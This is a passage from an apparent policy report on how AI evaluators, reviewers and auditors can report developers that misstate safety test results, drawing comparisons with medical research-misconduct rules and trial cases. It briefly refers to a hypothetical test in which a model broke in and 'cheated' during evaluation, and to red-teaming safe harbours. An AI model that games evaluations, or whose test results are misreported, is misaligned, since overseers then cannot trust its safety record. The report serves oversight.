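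### Protecting trade secrets and dangerous details

A report rarely needs to include everything the evaluator knows. To show that "below 10%" is misleading, the evaluator needs the published sentence, the true count, the date the developer received it and the records of the 11 exclusions. The developer's source code and the model's method of breaking in are irrelevant unless someone disputes the scoring, and leaving them out protects the developer's legitimate secrets.

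Different recipients also need different versions of a report. The table compares the break-in example with a report alleging that a developer falsely claimed nobody could get bioweapon instructions from its model.

| Recipient | Break-in example | Bioweapon example |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The published sentence, the true count and the dates | The number of successful attempts and their dates, with no prompts or answers |
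| An outside adviser | A general question with no figures or names | A general question about how developers normally report such tests |
| An authority | The records of the 50 runs and the messages about exclusions | The counts and dates first, then the prompts if qualified officials ask for them and can store them securely |
| The developer | The full evidence, if warning the company is safe | The full prompts, sent through a secure channel so that staff can block them |

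An evaluator can use a cryptographic hash to prove that it holds a dangerous file without sending it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The evaluator can put the hash in its report and leave the file with a lawyer. If an official later needs the file, recalculating the hash will show whether anyone has altered it. If the file's contents are short or predictable, the evaluator should add some random text before calculating the hash, because otherwise someone could guess the contents and use the hash to confirm the guess.

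Redaction can fail if a black box drawn over text in a PDF leaves the words underneath, or if the file still contains its author's name. It is safer to delete the sensitive text, create a new file and check it on another computer.

Some evidence is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children that a model has generated. An evaluator who suspects that a developer lied about safeguards against such images should never attach examples to a report. They should stop testing, contact the authority that handles this material and get legal advice.

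### Where to get advice first

An evaluator who isn't sure that anything is wrong can get an outside opinion without making a report. AIWI's *Third Opinion* service puts anonymous questions to independent experts:

1. The person sends a question through an online form that they can open only with the Tor network, which hides their location. The question must not include confidential information or anything that identifies them or their organisation.
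2. AIWI helps to refine the question, and together they choose the experts.
3. AIWI passes the answers and any follow-up questions back and forth. The first answers can take several weeks.
4. The person decides what to do next. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

In the break-in example, the evaluator could ask, "When is it acceptable for a developer to reclassify an outside tester's results as cheating, and what should it disclose?" Mentioning the 11 reclassified successes out of 15 would identify the test to anyone who knew about it.

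The service is for people who work on frontier AI "in some way, shape, or form", as well as lawyers and journalists, so a contracted evaluator seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a peer reviewer does, because one screening question is about the conduct of "your organization", but AIWI encourages people who are unsure to submit their question anyway. AIWI does not guarantee anonymity or that it will find an expert.

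AIWI's *Contact Hub* lists organisations that can help with a report itself. The details below come from AIWI's descriptions.

| Organisation | Where it works | What it offers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psst | US and UK | An encrypted system that matches similar reports, and consultations with lawyers | Free |
| The Signals Network | US and internationally | Help with the media, frequent free legal representation, safe housing and financial aid | Free |
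| Whistleblower Aid | US, with partner lawyers elsewhere | Legal representation, with about half its cases in technology | Free, except for a small share of any SEC award |
| WHISPeR | US | Legal representation, mainly in national security cases | Free |
| Government Accountability Project | US | Legal representation throughout a case | Reduced rates, sometimes free |
| Protect | UK | Confidential legal advice in about 3,000 cases a year, though it is not a law firm | Free |
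| Whistleblower-Netzwerk | Germany | Legal advice and psychological support | Free |

Psst's matching system could help reporters whose teams are so small that a complaint would be easy to trace to them. If employees of two evaluation organisations separately report that a developer misdescribed their results, the complaint no longer points to one small team. The system is less useful if only one outside organisation ran the disputed test.

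AIWI's descriptions of these groups mostly concern insiders and employees, so an outside evaluator should ask whether a group takes cases like theirs. AIWI says most of them will help people who don't yet know whether anyone broke a law, as long as the concern involves the public interest. An evaluation organisation in a contract dispute will probably also need its own law firm.

The evaluator should also ask whether the conversation is legally privileged, which normally means that a court can't force anyone to reveal it. AIWI warns that conversations with its staff are not privileged and tells people not to describe their specific concern when asking which group to contact.

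### What a peer reviewer should do

A peer reviewer who suspects false data in a developer's paper should tell the editor and not investigate alone unless the journal asks. This is the usual procedure, and it comes from the reviewer guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals. The reviewer therefore shouldn't write to the authors. Doing so could also reveal the reviewer's identity and give the authors time to prepare an explanation.

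The procedure for an unpublished paper in COPE's *What to do if you suspect fabricated data* works as follows:

1. The reviewer tells the editor, who asks for evidence if the reviewer hasn't supplied any.
2. The editor considers getting a second opinion from another reviewer.
3. The editor asks the author to explain.
4. If the explanation is satisfactory, the editor apologises to the author, tells the reviewer and continues the review if appropriate.
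5. If the author admits guilt or gives an unsatisfactory answer, the editor tells all the authors that the journal will contact their institution or a regulator. The editor then asks the institution to pass the concern to the author's superior or to the person responsible for research governance.

If the author doesn't reply, the editor can also contact the author's institution. COPE's *Fabricated data in a submitted manuscript* (2023) adds that the editor may need to coordinate with the co-authors' institutions. After publication, any reader can raise a suspicion with the editor. The steps are similar but may end in a published correction if the author made an honest mistake.

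A reviewer who reports a suspicion to the editor is making a confidential report, because the editor knows their name and the authors normally don't. But a paper may have only three or four reviewers, so the authors may recognise one from a very specific question. The editor can make this less likely by asking the authors for the complete run logs instead of repeating the reviewer's exact suspicion.

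Much AI research appears at conferences instead of in journals. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine-learning conferences, a reviewer can send a private message to the area chair, who oversees a group of papers, or to the programme chairs, who run the whole review. In recent years, reviewers at all three have also been able to flag papers for ethics review. ICLR's code of ethics forbids researchers from fabricating data or misrepresenting results, so a reviewer there can cite a specific rule. ICLR also publishes its reviews, so a reviewer should not put the suspicion in the review itself.

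Conference chairs can reject a paper, but they can't make a company hand over its run logs. They also have little time to investigate, since they must decide on thousands of papers within a few months. The programme chairs usually change every year, so a complaint that arrives after the conference may reach people who never handled the paper. Procedures change too, so a reviewer should check the current year's instructions.

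### When the authors work for the developer

COPE's procedure relies on the authors' institution to investigate. A university can appoint investigators from another department. If the authors work for an AI developer, the institution is the company whose safety claim is in doubt.

Other recipients may be no more independent. The Council of Science Editors' *3.3 Reporting Suspect Manuscripts* says an editor may notify the submitting author, all the authors, their employer, the study's funder and an agency with jurisdiction. If the developer employs every author and funded the study, the first four recipients are the developer or its staff.

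There may also be no suitable agency. The guidance gives the US Office of Research Integrity as an example, which handles research funded by the Public Health Service. COPE's example is the General Medical Council, which can stop a doctor from practising in the UK. AI researchers have no equivalent licensing body because they don't need a licence.

The editor can still ask for a response from someone outside the research team, such as the developer's chief lawyer or a board committee. If a co-author works at a university, the editor can also ask the university to investigate. The university could question the co-author and examine the data that person holds, even if the developer refused to cooperate.

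If nobody will investigate, the editor can still reject the paper or, after publication, retract it. Neither step would correct the same claim in a system card. The reviewer could report that claim to the developer or an authority, but should get advice before sharing the unpublished manuscript, which reviewers normally have to keep confidential.

### Safe harbours for researchers without a contract

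Researchers without a contract often test models through ordinary accounts, so the developer's terms of service apply to them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms for most leading systems discouraged tests of sensitive flaws. They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work.

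"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy. It would treat their tests as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any terms of service that forbade the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. In return, researchers would respect privacy, avoid damage, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days.

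Neither promise would protect researchers from criminal charges. Their value also depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves in the security policies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed, so either company could have withdrawn protection from a researcher whose results it disliked.

Adoption has been partial. After reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, which accepts reports of serious safety and abuse risks that are not security vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) mainly covers security vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Anthropic's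 terms as supporting researchers' right to publish but asking them to coordinate the timing with the company.

In January, HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other businesses, announced a standard text called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise that they won't sue researchers, will grant them limited exemptions from restrictive terms and will support them if someone else takes legal action. HackerOne also says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw protection retroactively. The announcement named no company that had adopted the text. It mentioned Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has made these promises.

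These safe harbours cover tests of how a model behaves, so a researcher who accuses the developer of misreporting could still face a defamation claim. To prevent this, the developer would need to extend its promise to good-faith statements about the accuracy of its published results.

### Flaw reports and allegations of misreporting

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let reporters stay anonymous: Anthropic's HackerOne form, the AI Incident Database and CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to security vulnerabilities. Longpre and Appel had already recommended that developers let researchers report flaws anonymously and stay in contact while staff fix them.

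FLARE-AI is an online form that creates one report for several recipients. It has six required fields, and the reporter can download the finished report without giving a name or sending it to anyone. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released the form in July as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026).

The FLARE-AI form is for flaws and incidents involving AI systems, so it does not cover a false statement in a system card. Longpre and colleagues also say that FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for particular regulators, such as the EU's AI Office.

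Anyone using FLARE-AI to report suspected misreporting should check the recipients, which it preselects based on what the report describes. They can include the developer, which the researcher may not want to warn yet. A researcher who has found a flaw and also suspects misreporting could use FLARE-AI for the flaw alone, but should first consider whether that report would reveal the suspicion.

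## How medicine handles suspected misreporting of trial results

Medicine has for decades had formal procedures for dealing with false data. In the United States, the procedure depends on who paid for the research. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees misconduct cases in research that the government's health agencies fund. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can go on sale, oversees the trials that companies run to win its approval. Company trials are more like AI safety tests, because the company that makes the product also pays for the tests and announces the results.

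### What counts as research misconduct

The rules for publicly funded research are in a federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 93. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) is the regulation's first major revision since 2005 and applies to allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026.

Part 93 defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Falsification includes leaving out data so that the record misrepresents the research. An investigator must also show three things:

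- the conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community;
- the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, where "recklessly" means with indifference to a known risk of false data;
- the allegation is more likely true than not.

The break-in example, in which a developer reclassified 11 of 15 successes and reported a rate "below 10%", could fit this definition of falsification. A departure from accepted practices would be the hardest of the three points to show, because AI testers have not agreed on how to count a model's cheating.

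Part 93 normally covers only misconduct from the six years before the allegation. The limit does not apply if the researcher has since reused the suspect data for their own benefit, or if the misconduct could seriously harm public health or safety.

### How a university investigates

Suppose a statistician suspects that a researcher at another university invented the results for 40 patients in a study with a federal health grant. She can write to that university's research integrity officer or to ORI, and she doesn't need any connection to the study. eCFR's *Responsibilities of Institutions*, the government's online text of this part of the regulation, sets out what the university must then do:

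1. **Assessment.** The officer promptly checks whether the allegation describes research misconduct, whether the study falls under Part 93, and whether the allegation is credible and specific enough to lead to evidence.
2. **Inquiry.** If it passes all three checks, the university secures the records and takes a first look at the evidence, normally within 90 days. It cannot find anyone guilty at this stage.
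3. **Investigation.** If the allegation may have substance, the university has 30 days to begin a full investigation and another 180 days to complete it, unless ORI agrees to an extension. It must interview both the researcher and the statistician.
4. **Oversight.** ORI reviews the university's work, can ask for more evidence and can make its own finding of misconduct.

Whenever possible, the university must collect the records before or when it tells the researcher about the allegation. An AI evaluator who writes to a developer has no such safeguard. Under Part 93, if a researcher deliberately destroys records after learning of an allegation, that counts as evidence of misconduct.

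After a finding, HHS can require a correction or retraction, supervise the researcher's future grants, or end current ones, according to eCFR's *Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. Health agencies may release research money only to universities and other institutions that have promised ORI to follow the rules, and ORI can cancel an institution's standing if it seriously or repeatedly breaks that promise.

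The university must take "all reasonable and practical steps" to protect the statistician's position and reputation and to prevent retaliation by the accused researcher or anyone else at the institution. It must disclose her name only to people who need to know it. Holland & Knight's *ORI Issues New Confidentiality Guidance Under The Revised Research Misconduct Regulations* (2026) notes that the revised rules extend this confidentiality to witnesses and let the institution decide who needs to know.

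These protections have limits. The duty of confidentiality ends once the university makes a final finding of misconduct. The university doesn't have to tell the statistician whether its inquiry led to an investigation. She can complain to ORI about retaliation, but she would probably need a separate whistleblower law to sue for compensation.

### Why most company trials fall outside Part 93

Part 93 covers biomedical and behavioural research that the US Public Health Service funds, and applications for that funding. The service includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A drug company that accepts an NIH grant must follow Part 93 for that research. If the company pays for a trial itself, Part 93 normally doesn't apply, even if university doctors treat the patients. The university may still investigate its doctors under its own policy.

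ORI's remit also excludes the FDA's regulatory work. FDA's *Policy for Responding to Allegations of Research Misconduct* (2026) explains that the agency uses Part 93 for its own scientists, but this does not give ORI authority over company trials.

AI developers' safety tests fall outside Part 93 for the same reason. ORI published guidance on generative AI in August 2026, but it concerns researchers who use AI tools in publicly funded health research, according to Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct* (2026). The guidance would cover a biologist who used a chatbot to invent data, but not a developer that misreported how much the chatbot could help a biologist.

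### Who must report a problem in a company trial

A company responsible for a trial is called its sponsor. It recruits doctors, called investigators, to treat patients at hospitals and clinics, and sends monitors to compare the data with patients' charts. Many sponsors hire a contractor to do the monitoring. An ethics board approves the trial and protects the participants.

Large trials often have a data monitoring committee too, a group of independent experts who see the results as they accumulate and advise the sponsor whether to continue. The sponsor's own staff usually can't see which treatment each patient received, because knowing could bias how they run the trial. FDA regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research, but sponsors often appoint one voluntarily.

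| Role | What they see | Whom they must tell | Whom else they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site monitor | Patient charts and consent forms | The sponsor or contractor they work for | The FDA |
| Ethics board | The trial plan, consent forms and reports of problems | The FDA, if the board suspends or ends its approval or learns of serious or continuing violations | The sponsor and the investigator's hospital |
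| Data monitoring committee | Accumulating results for each treatment | The sponsor | Depends on the committee's charter |
| Sponsor | Data from every site | The FDA, if it ends an investigator's participation because of violations | The FDA, about a suspicion alone |
| Patients, site staff and others | Varies | Usually nobody outside the trial | The FDA |

Anyone can complain to the FDA about a trial, but the agency decides whether to act. Its inspectors can visit the site and compare the original charts with the data the sponsor submitted. If the two don't match, the FDA can exclude the site's data, ban the investigator from future drug trials or refer the case to prosecutors. The statistician's complaint under Part 93, by contrast, would go first to the researcher's own university.

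### The reporting rule that the FDA abandoned

Sponsors have no general duty to tell the FDA that they suspect someone of falsifying data. FDA's *Reporting Information Regarding Falsification of Data* (2010) proposed requiring sponsors to report any information that a person "has, or may have" falsified data in studies involving people or animals. Sponsors would have had 45 calendar days after learning of such information to report it, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Proposed Rule Requires Reporting Suspected Falsification of Data* (2010).

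Medtech Insight's *FDA Cancels Proposed Rule On Clinical Trial Malfeasance* (2018) reports that industry criticised the proposal. The FDA withdrew it in September 2018 in *Use of Materials Derived from Cattle in Medical Products* (2018), a notice named after an unrelated proposal that the agency dropped at the same time. The FDA argued that sponsors already had to notify it when they ended an investigator's participation, and that ethics boards had to notify it when they suspended or ended approval of a study. After reviewing recent data, it concluded that it was receiving adequate notice of falsification.

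The weakness in this argument is that both duties begin only after someone has taken action. A sponsor that suspects an investigator but keeps working with them may not have to report anything. The duties also do little about falsification in the sponsor's own laboratories. Knowingly giving the FDA false data is still a crime, but a sponsor that only suspects a problem can avoid finding out for certain by not investigating very hard.

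Mondaq's *Aaron Josephson Weighs In on Debate over FDA Data Falsification Rule* describes how the debate over the 2010 proposal returned in 2019, when the FDA announced that someone had manipulated animal data in the application for Zolgensma, a newly approved gene therapy. The FDA said the manufacturer had known about the problem before the approval in May but didn't tell the agency until late June. The FDA still thought the therapy should stay on the market. A 45-day deadline would probably have required the manufacturer to report the problem before the FDA made its decision.

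### AstraZeneca's 79% figure

In March 2021 a data monitoring committee, the Data and Safety Monitoring Board, publicly forced AstraZeneca to update its COVID-19 vaccine trial results within days. AstraZeneca led the trial, which took place in the United States and South America. Two US government bodies supported it: the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which is part of NIH, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority.

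At 7 a.m. London time on Monday 22 March, AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic COVID-19. It based the figure on 141 cases among 32,449 participants (*AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19*, 2021). The same day, NIH welcomed the results and said that the board had found no safety concerns (*Investigational AstraZeneca vaccine prevents COVID-19*, 2021).

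Late that evening, the board told AstraZeneca and both government bodies that it was worried about the announcement. In its letter, the board put the vaccine's efficacy at 69% to 74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021), which cites the New York Times. ContagionLive summarised the letter as accusing the company of deliberately misleading the public. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, described it more mildly as "a rather harsh note" about data that might "be misleading a bit", according to NTD's *AstraZeneca May Have Used Outdated Information in COVID-19 Vaccine Trial* (2021).

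NIAID made the dispute public in a statement soon after midnight in Washington. It said that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information that gave "an incomplete view of the efficacy data", and urged the company to work with the board and publish up-to-date figures as quickly as possible. Healthcare Purchasing News' *NIAID questions AstraZeneca vaccine test data* reproduces most of the statement.

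AstraZeneca replied within hours. HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021) reports that the 79% came from a pre-planned interim analysis of data up to 17 February. AstraZeneca said its preliminary look at the newer data gave consistent results, and promised to release them within 48 hours.

The updated efficacy figure was 76%. AstraZeneca said in *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy* (2021) that it had presented the new results to the board. PharmTech's *AstraZeneca Confirms Vaccine Efficacy with Phase III Primary Analysis* (2021) dates the release to 25 March and says the new analysis included 190 cases, 49 more than the earlier one. When the researchers published the trial in a medical journal that September, the figure was 74%.

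By a rough calculation, the 49 cases that the earlier cut-off date left out would, on their own, give an efficacy of about 66%. Twice as many participants received the vaccine as the placebo, so the vaccine's efficacy is about 1 − v ÷ (2p), where v is the number of cases in the vaccine group and p the number in the placebo group. For 141 cases, an efficacy of 79% implies about 42 cases in the vaccine group and 99 in the placebo group. For 190 cases, 76% implies about 62 and 128. The 49 additional cases therefore included about 20 in the vaccine group and 29 in the placebo group, and 1 − 20 ÷ (2 × 29) is about 66%.

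The 79% figure was an accurate result from a planned analysis, and a drop to 76% would probably have changed few people's decisions about vaccination. The board objected that AstraZeneca had chosen older, more favourable figures when newer ones were available. Outdated test results in a system card can mislead readers in the same way.

### Why the correction took only three days

The board could object the same day because it already had the newer data and didn't need to ask AstraZeneca for access or persuade anyone to repeat the trial. An AI evaluator who tested only one checkpoint would often have to ask the developer how later checkpoints performed.

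The board could also report its concern to a public body, NIAID. NIAID could confirm that the concern came from the trial's own experts, and it published the statement in its own name, so no board member had to speak to the press. NIAID could not order AstraZeneca to change its figures, but the company planned to ask the FDA for emergency authorisation, and the FDA would want the newer data anyway.

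Few trials offer such good conditions. Most company trials have no government partner, so their monitoring committees normally report only to the sponsor. The pandemic also made the result unusually urgent. A dispute over an ordinary drug might have stayed private for months.

Going public so quickly had a drawback. KFF Health News' *AstraZeneca Will Release More Vaccine Data As Health Officials Detail Worries* describes fears that the dispute had damaged trust in the vaccine, which Fauci still called "likely a very good vaccine". NIAID could perhaps have given AstraZeneca another day to correct the announcement quietly, but people would have kept relying on the 79% figure, and the public might never have learned why it changed.

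### Ketek: warnings that stopped at the sponsor

In the Ketek case, someone also noticed a problem early, but her warning didn't reach the regulator. Ketek is the brand name of telithromycin, an antibiotic made by Aventis, which later became part of Sanofi. The FDA wanted more evidence about the drug's safety, including its effects on the liver, so Aventis ran Study 3014, a trial with more than 24,000 patients, and hired a contractor, PPD, to help monitor the sites.

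In early 2002, a PPD monitor named Ann Marie Cisneros visited a clinic in Gadsden, Alabama, run by Anne Kirkman Campbell. Campbell had enrolled more than 400 patients, more than any other investigator in the trial. Cisneros told a congressional subcommittee in 2008 that she had seen several signs of fraud, including suspicious consent forms and an implausible lack of dropouts. She reported her concerns within PPD, and Aventis heard about them too.

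Aventis looked into the site but did not treat the problems as fraud. In July 2002 it sent the FDA the trial results, including Kirkman Campbell's data. The company later said it had not known about the fraud at the time, but Cisneros testified that both PPD and Aventis had known.

During a routine inspection that autumn, prompted by the number of patients enrolled at the clinic, the FDA discovered that Kirkman Campbell had invented patients. She later pleaded guilty to fraud and received a 57-month prison sentence.

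In a 2007 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, David Ross, who had worked on the FDA's review of Ketek, described what happened after the inspection. In January 2003 the agency presented Study 3014 to its outside advisers without telling them about the problems with the data, and they recommended approval. The FDA eventually decided not to rely on the study, but it approved the drug in 2004 based on other evidence, including safety reports from countries where it was already on sale. In 2007, after reports of severe liver damage, the agency withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

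Cisneros had seen the original records, just as AstraZeneca's monitoring board had seen the newer data. But her employer worked for Aventis, and neither company had a clear duty to tell the FDA about a suspicion. The 2010 proposal would have required Aventis to report within 45 days that an investigator might have falsified data. An AI evaluator who is allowed to report only to the developer's safety team is in much the same position as Cisneros.

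### Slow investigations and conflicts of interest

Critics think medicine's system is too slow and leaves too much to institutions with a stake in the result. Under Part 93, a university can take 300 days from the start of an inquiry to the end of an investigation without asking for an extension, and ORI's review comes after that. An AI developer might release several new models in that time.

ORI also makes few findings of its own. According to The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025), it had announced two by mid-December, the fewest since at least 2006. It usually averages about ten a year. The article also describes job cuts at HHS and frequent changes in ORI's leadership.

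Findings by the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) understate how often institutions find misconduct. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), ORI closed 127 cases that year after institutions had finished investigating. It made its own finding of misconduct in 2 and agreed that there was no misconduct in 43. In the other 82, the institution had found misconduct, but ORI declined to pursue the case because it decided that a separate federal finding was unnecessary or that the institution's own penalties were enough. Martin and Merrill (2026) report similar figures for 2024, with 6 findings by ORI and 43 cases it declined to pursue. The public rarely hears about the cases ORI declines, because ORI publishes its own findings but institutions can usually keep theirs private.

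In 2023 HHS tried to change this by proposing to let ORI publish notices about institutions' investigations even when ORI had made no finding. It dropped the proposal after many commenters objected that the notices would breach confidentiality and exceed ORI's authority. HHS also extended the time for an inquiry from 60 to 90 days at commenters' request. Institutions submitted most of the comments, so the organisations that conduct the investigations had a large influence on the rules. Some of what they asked for also protects researchers who turn out to be innocent.

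A university may want to protect a scientist who brings in large grants. Part 93 bans people with unresolved conflicts of interest from running an investigation, but the university still chooses the investigators and employs many of them. AI developers have a stronger conflict of interest, because a finding of misreporting could affect sales of their main product.

The FDA is more independent of the companies it regulates, but it can inspect only a small share of trial sites. HHS's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the agency had inspected about 1% of sites over the previous few years. Even when inspectors find serious problems, doctors may never learn about them. The journalist Charles Seife examined 78 journal articles about trials in which the FDA had found significant violations, and reported in 2015 that only 3 mentioned the violations.

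### Which features could work for AI

| Feature | Medicine | AI safety testing | Could it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | Part 93 defines fabrication and falsification for publicly funded research | None that covers the whole field | Yes, but testers would also need to agree on accepted practices |
| Registered protocols | Sponsors must register most drug trials publicly | No general requirement | Yes, with secret details sealed |
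| Retained raw data | Sponsors and investigators must keep trial records | Depends on the contract and on a few new laws | Yes |
| Regulator that can inspect | The FDA | The EU's AI Office can demand records and test models. The US has no equivalent | Only through legislation |
| Duty to report | Applies to some events, but not to every suspicion | Mostly depends on the contract | Yes, through contracts or legislation |
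| Sanctions | Loss of grants, rejected data, bans and prosecution | Fines for some false statements | Partly, because AI developers mostly need neither grants nor approval |

Registered protocols would probably help most for the least effort. A drug company has to describe its trial and main measure of success in a public register around the time the trial begins. Registration makes it harder to change the measure after seeing the results, though it doesn't prevent fraud. AstraZeneca could use its plan to show that it hadn't invented the interim analysis to get a better number.

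An AI developer could file a similar plan with an outside body before testing a model. The plan would specify the checkpoint, the tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the grounds for excluding a run. In the break-in example, the plan would show whether the developer had a rule on cheating before anyone saw the 15 successes.

One practical objection is that publishing the tasks could help attackers or let developers train models on them, but the outside body could keep the plan sealed until a dispute arose. Another is that testers often improve their methods as they learn how a model behaves. Drug companies deal with a similar problem by filing dated amendments, and developers could do the same.

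Retaining data is easier in AI than in medicine. A developer can cheaply store every prompt, answer and score from a test. If it also keeps the checkpoint and the software around it, an investigator can rerun the test, whereas nobody can repeat a patient's treatment under the same conditions. Part 93's rule about destroyed records could also be adapted for AI. A contract could let the evaluator publish its own count if the developer deletes run logs after receiving a complaint.

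Data monitoring committees would be harder to copy. In many trials the sponsor's staff must not see the results for each treatment while the trial continues, so someone independent has to see them. An AI developer has no such reason to avoid its own test results, so it doesn't need an outside committee to look at them. A contract or law would therefore have to give a committee access to the results and specify a public body it could tell if the developer misdescribed them. Embedded evaluators already have some of that access, but mostly lack an agreed public body to tell.

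FDA inspections are effective partly because a company can't sell a new drug without approval. If the agency distrusts a site's data, it can exclude that data, and the company may need to run another trial. In the US, an AI developer can usually release a model without anyone's approval, so an inspector who found false test results would have less power to make the developer fix them. The EU's AI Office has power closer to the FDA's, because it can order a developer to withdraw a model.

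Part 93 also depends on public money. Universities follow it because they could otherwise lose federal health funding, but large AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers. Governments could create a similar incentive by buying AI models only from developers that keep their test records and let outsiders investigate complaints. The incentive would be strongest for developers that rely on government contracts.

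The cost of such a system would probably be modest for a large developer. HHS estimated that paperwork under the revised rules would take 230 institutions about 221,000 hours and cost $24.5 million a year, or roughly 960 hours and $106,000 each. AI investigations could cost more, because experts might have to repeat expensive tests, but only a few companies train the most advanced models.

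## Why third parties rarely report

Nobody knows how often AI evaluators and auditors report suspected misreporting. No regulator, developer or evaluators' association appears to publish a count. The EU AI Office opened its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025, according to Pingen, but the Commission does not seem to have released any figures for it. California's annual summaries will leave out complaints from outsiders.

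Public cases are scarce too. METR has objected to an inaccurate sentence in an Anthropic report, and the Midas Project has used public documents to accuse OpenAI of ignoring its own framework. There is no well-known case of an evaluator with inside access accusing a developer of knowingly publishing a false safety result. Some evaluators may have complained confidentially to an authority. Others may have got a false sentence removed with a private letter, and the only public evidence would be a changed web page.

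### A hypothetical year with 20 cases

Suppose developers misreport 20 safety results in one year, and outsiders see the relevant evidence in 30% of these cases, recognise the problem in half of those, and report 30% of the ones they recognise. The expected number of reports is 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.9, or about one. Nobody has measured these percentages, so the example shows only how losses at each step can leave few reports.

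A year with no reports would not be unusual. Each case has a 4.5% chance of leading to a report, so if the cases are independent, the chance that none of the 20 does is 0.955²⁰, or about 40%. With 5 cases, it would be about 79%. The absence of reports is therefore only weak evidence that there were 5 cases rather than 20.

| Assumption | Cases seen | Cases recognised | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
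| As above | 6 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Outsiders see 60% of cases | 12 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Outsiders report every case they recognise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Both changes | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Better legal protection would mainly affect the last step, the decision to report. Even if everyone who recognised a case reported it, authorities would hear about only 3 of the 20, because no outsider would have recognised the other 17.

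### Limited access and unclear standards

Most evaluators never see the evidence that would expose a false statement, because they know their own results but not the developer's. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have also reportedly withheld details of their models and demanded very short deadlines. An evaluator struggling to finish its own tests has little time to check how the developer described someone else's tests.

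Developers also decide when to let outsiders in. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer may be more willing to arrange a one-off assessment when it expects good news. Outsiders would then tend to see the results that the developer had least reason to misreport. A fixed end date can also discourage evaluators from investigating anything unexpected, because that would delay the work they had agreed to finish.

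Access can cause disagreement even after a developer agrees to an investigation. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI staff were divided over how much METR should see when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, worried that METR would see too little.

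An evaluator who notices a discrepancy may not know whether it counts as misreporting. AI testers have no shared definition of the term, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a defensible scoring choice can change a result. An evaluator who alleges misreporting could look foolish if other experts think the developer's choice was reasonable. Most would probably ask for a correction instead. If the developer agrees, nobody needs to ask whether it knew the statement was false. That may be the best result for a single false statement, but if a developer's false statements always make its models look safer, the pattern could go unnoticed because each evaluator knows only about the correction it requested.

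### Dependence on developers for access and income

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assemblymember behind the state's law on registering AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators feel they must watch what they say about a developer so it will "let us back in". She asked what they were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts.

Her account is second-hand, and she did not say how many evaluators had told her this. Being careful could also mean choosing a milder adjective, which is much less serious than ignoring a false figure. But evaluators do have the incentive she describes, because one that reports a developer may lose the access its next year's work depends on, while most of the benefit of the report goes to customers and the public.

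Critics often compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. According to Scholl in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, when someone at an agency thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Risky mortgage securities therefore carried grades that investors took as a sign of safety.

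The comparison with rating agencies fits commercial auditors best, especially if the law requires an audit but lets the developer choose the auditor. It fits nonprofit evaluators less well. METR, for example, relies on donations and has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Such an evaluator has no fee to lose, but it still needs access. It also has less leverage than a rating agency because banks needed a rating to sell many of their securities, while most developers can release a model without any outside evaluation.

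The penalties for a lax auditor may also be small. Scholl notes that the accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of only $745,000. A fine of that size would give an auditor with years of fees to earn from a large AI developer little financial reason to be strict.

### Few employers and shared investments

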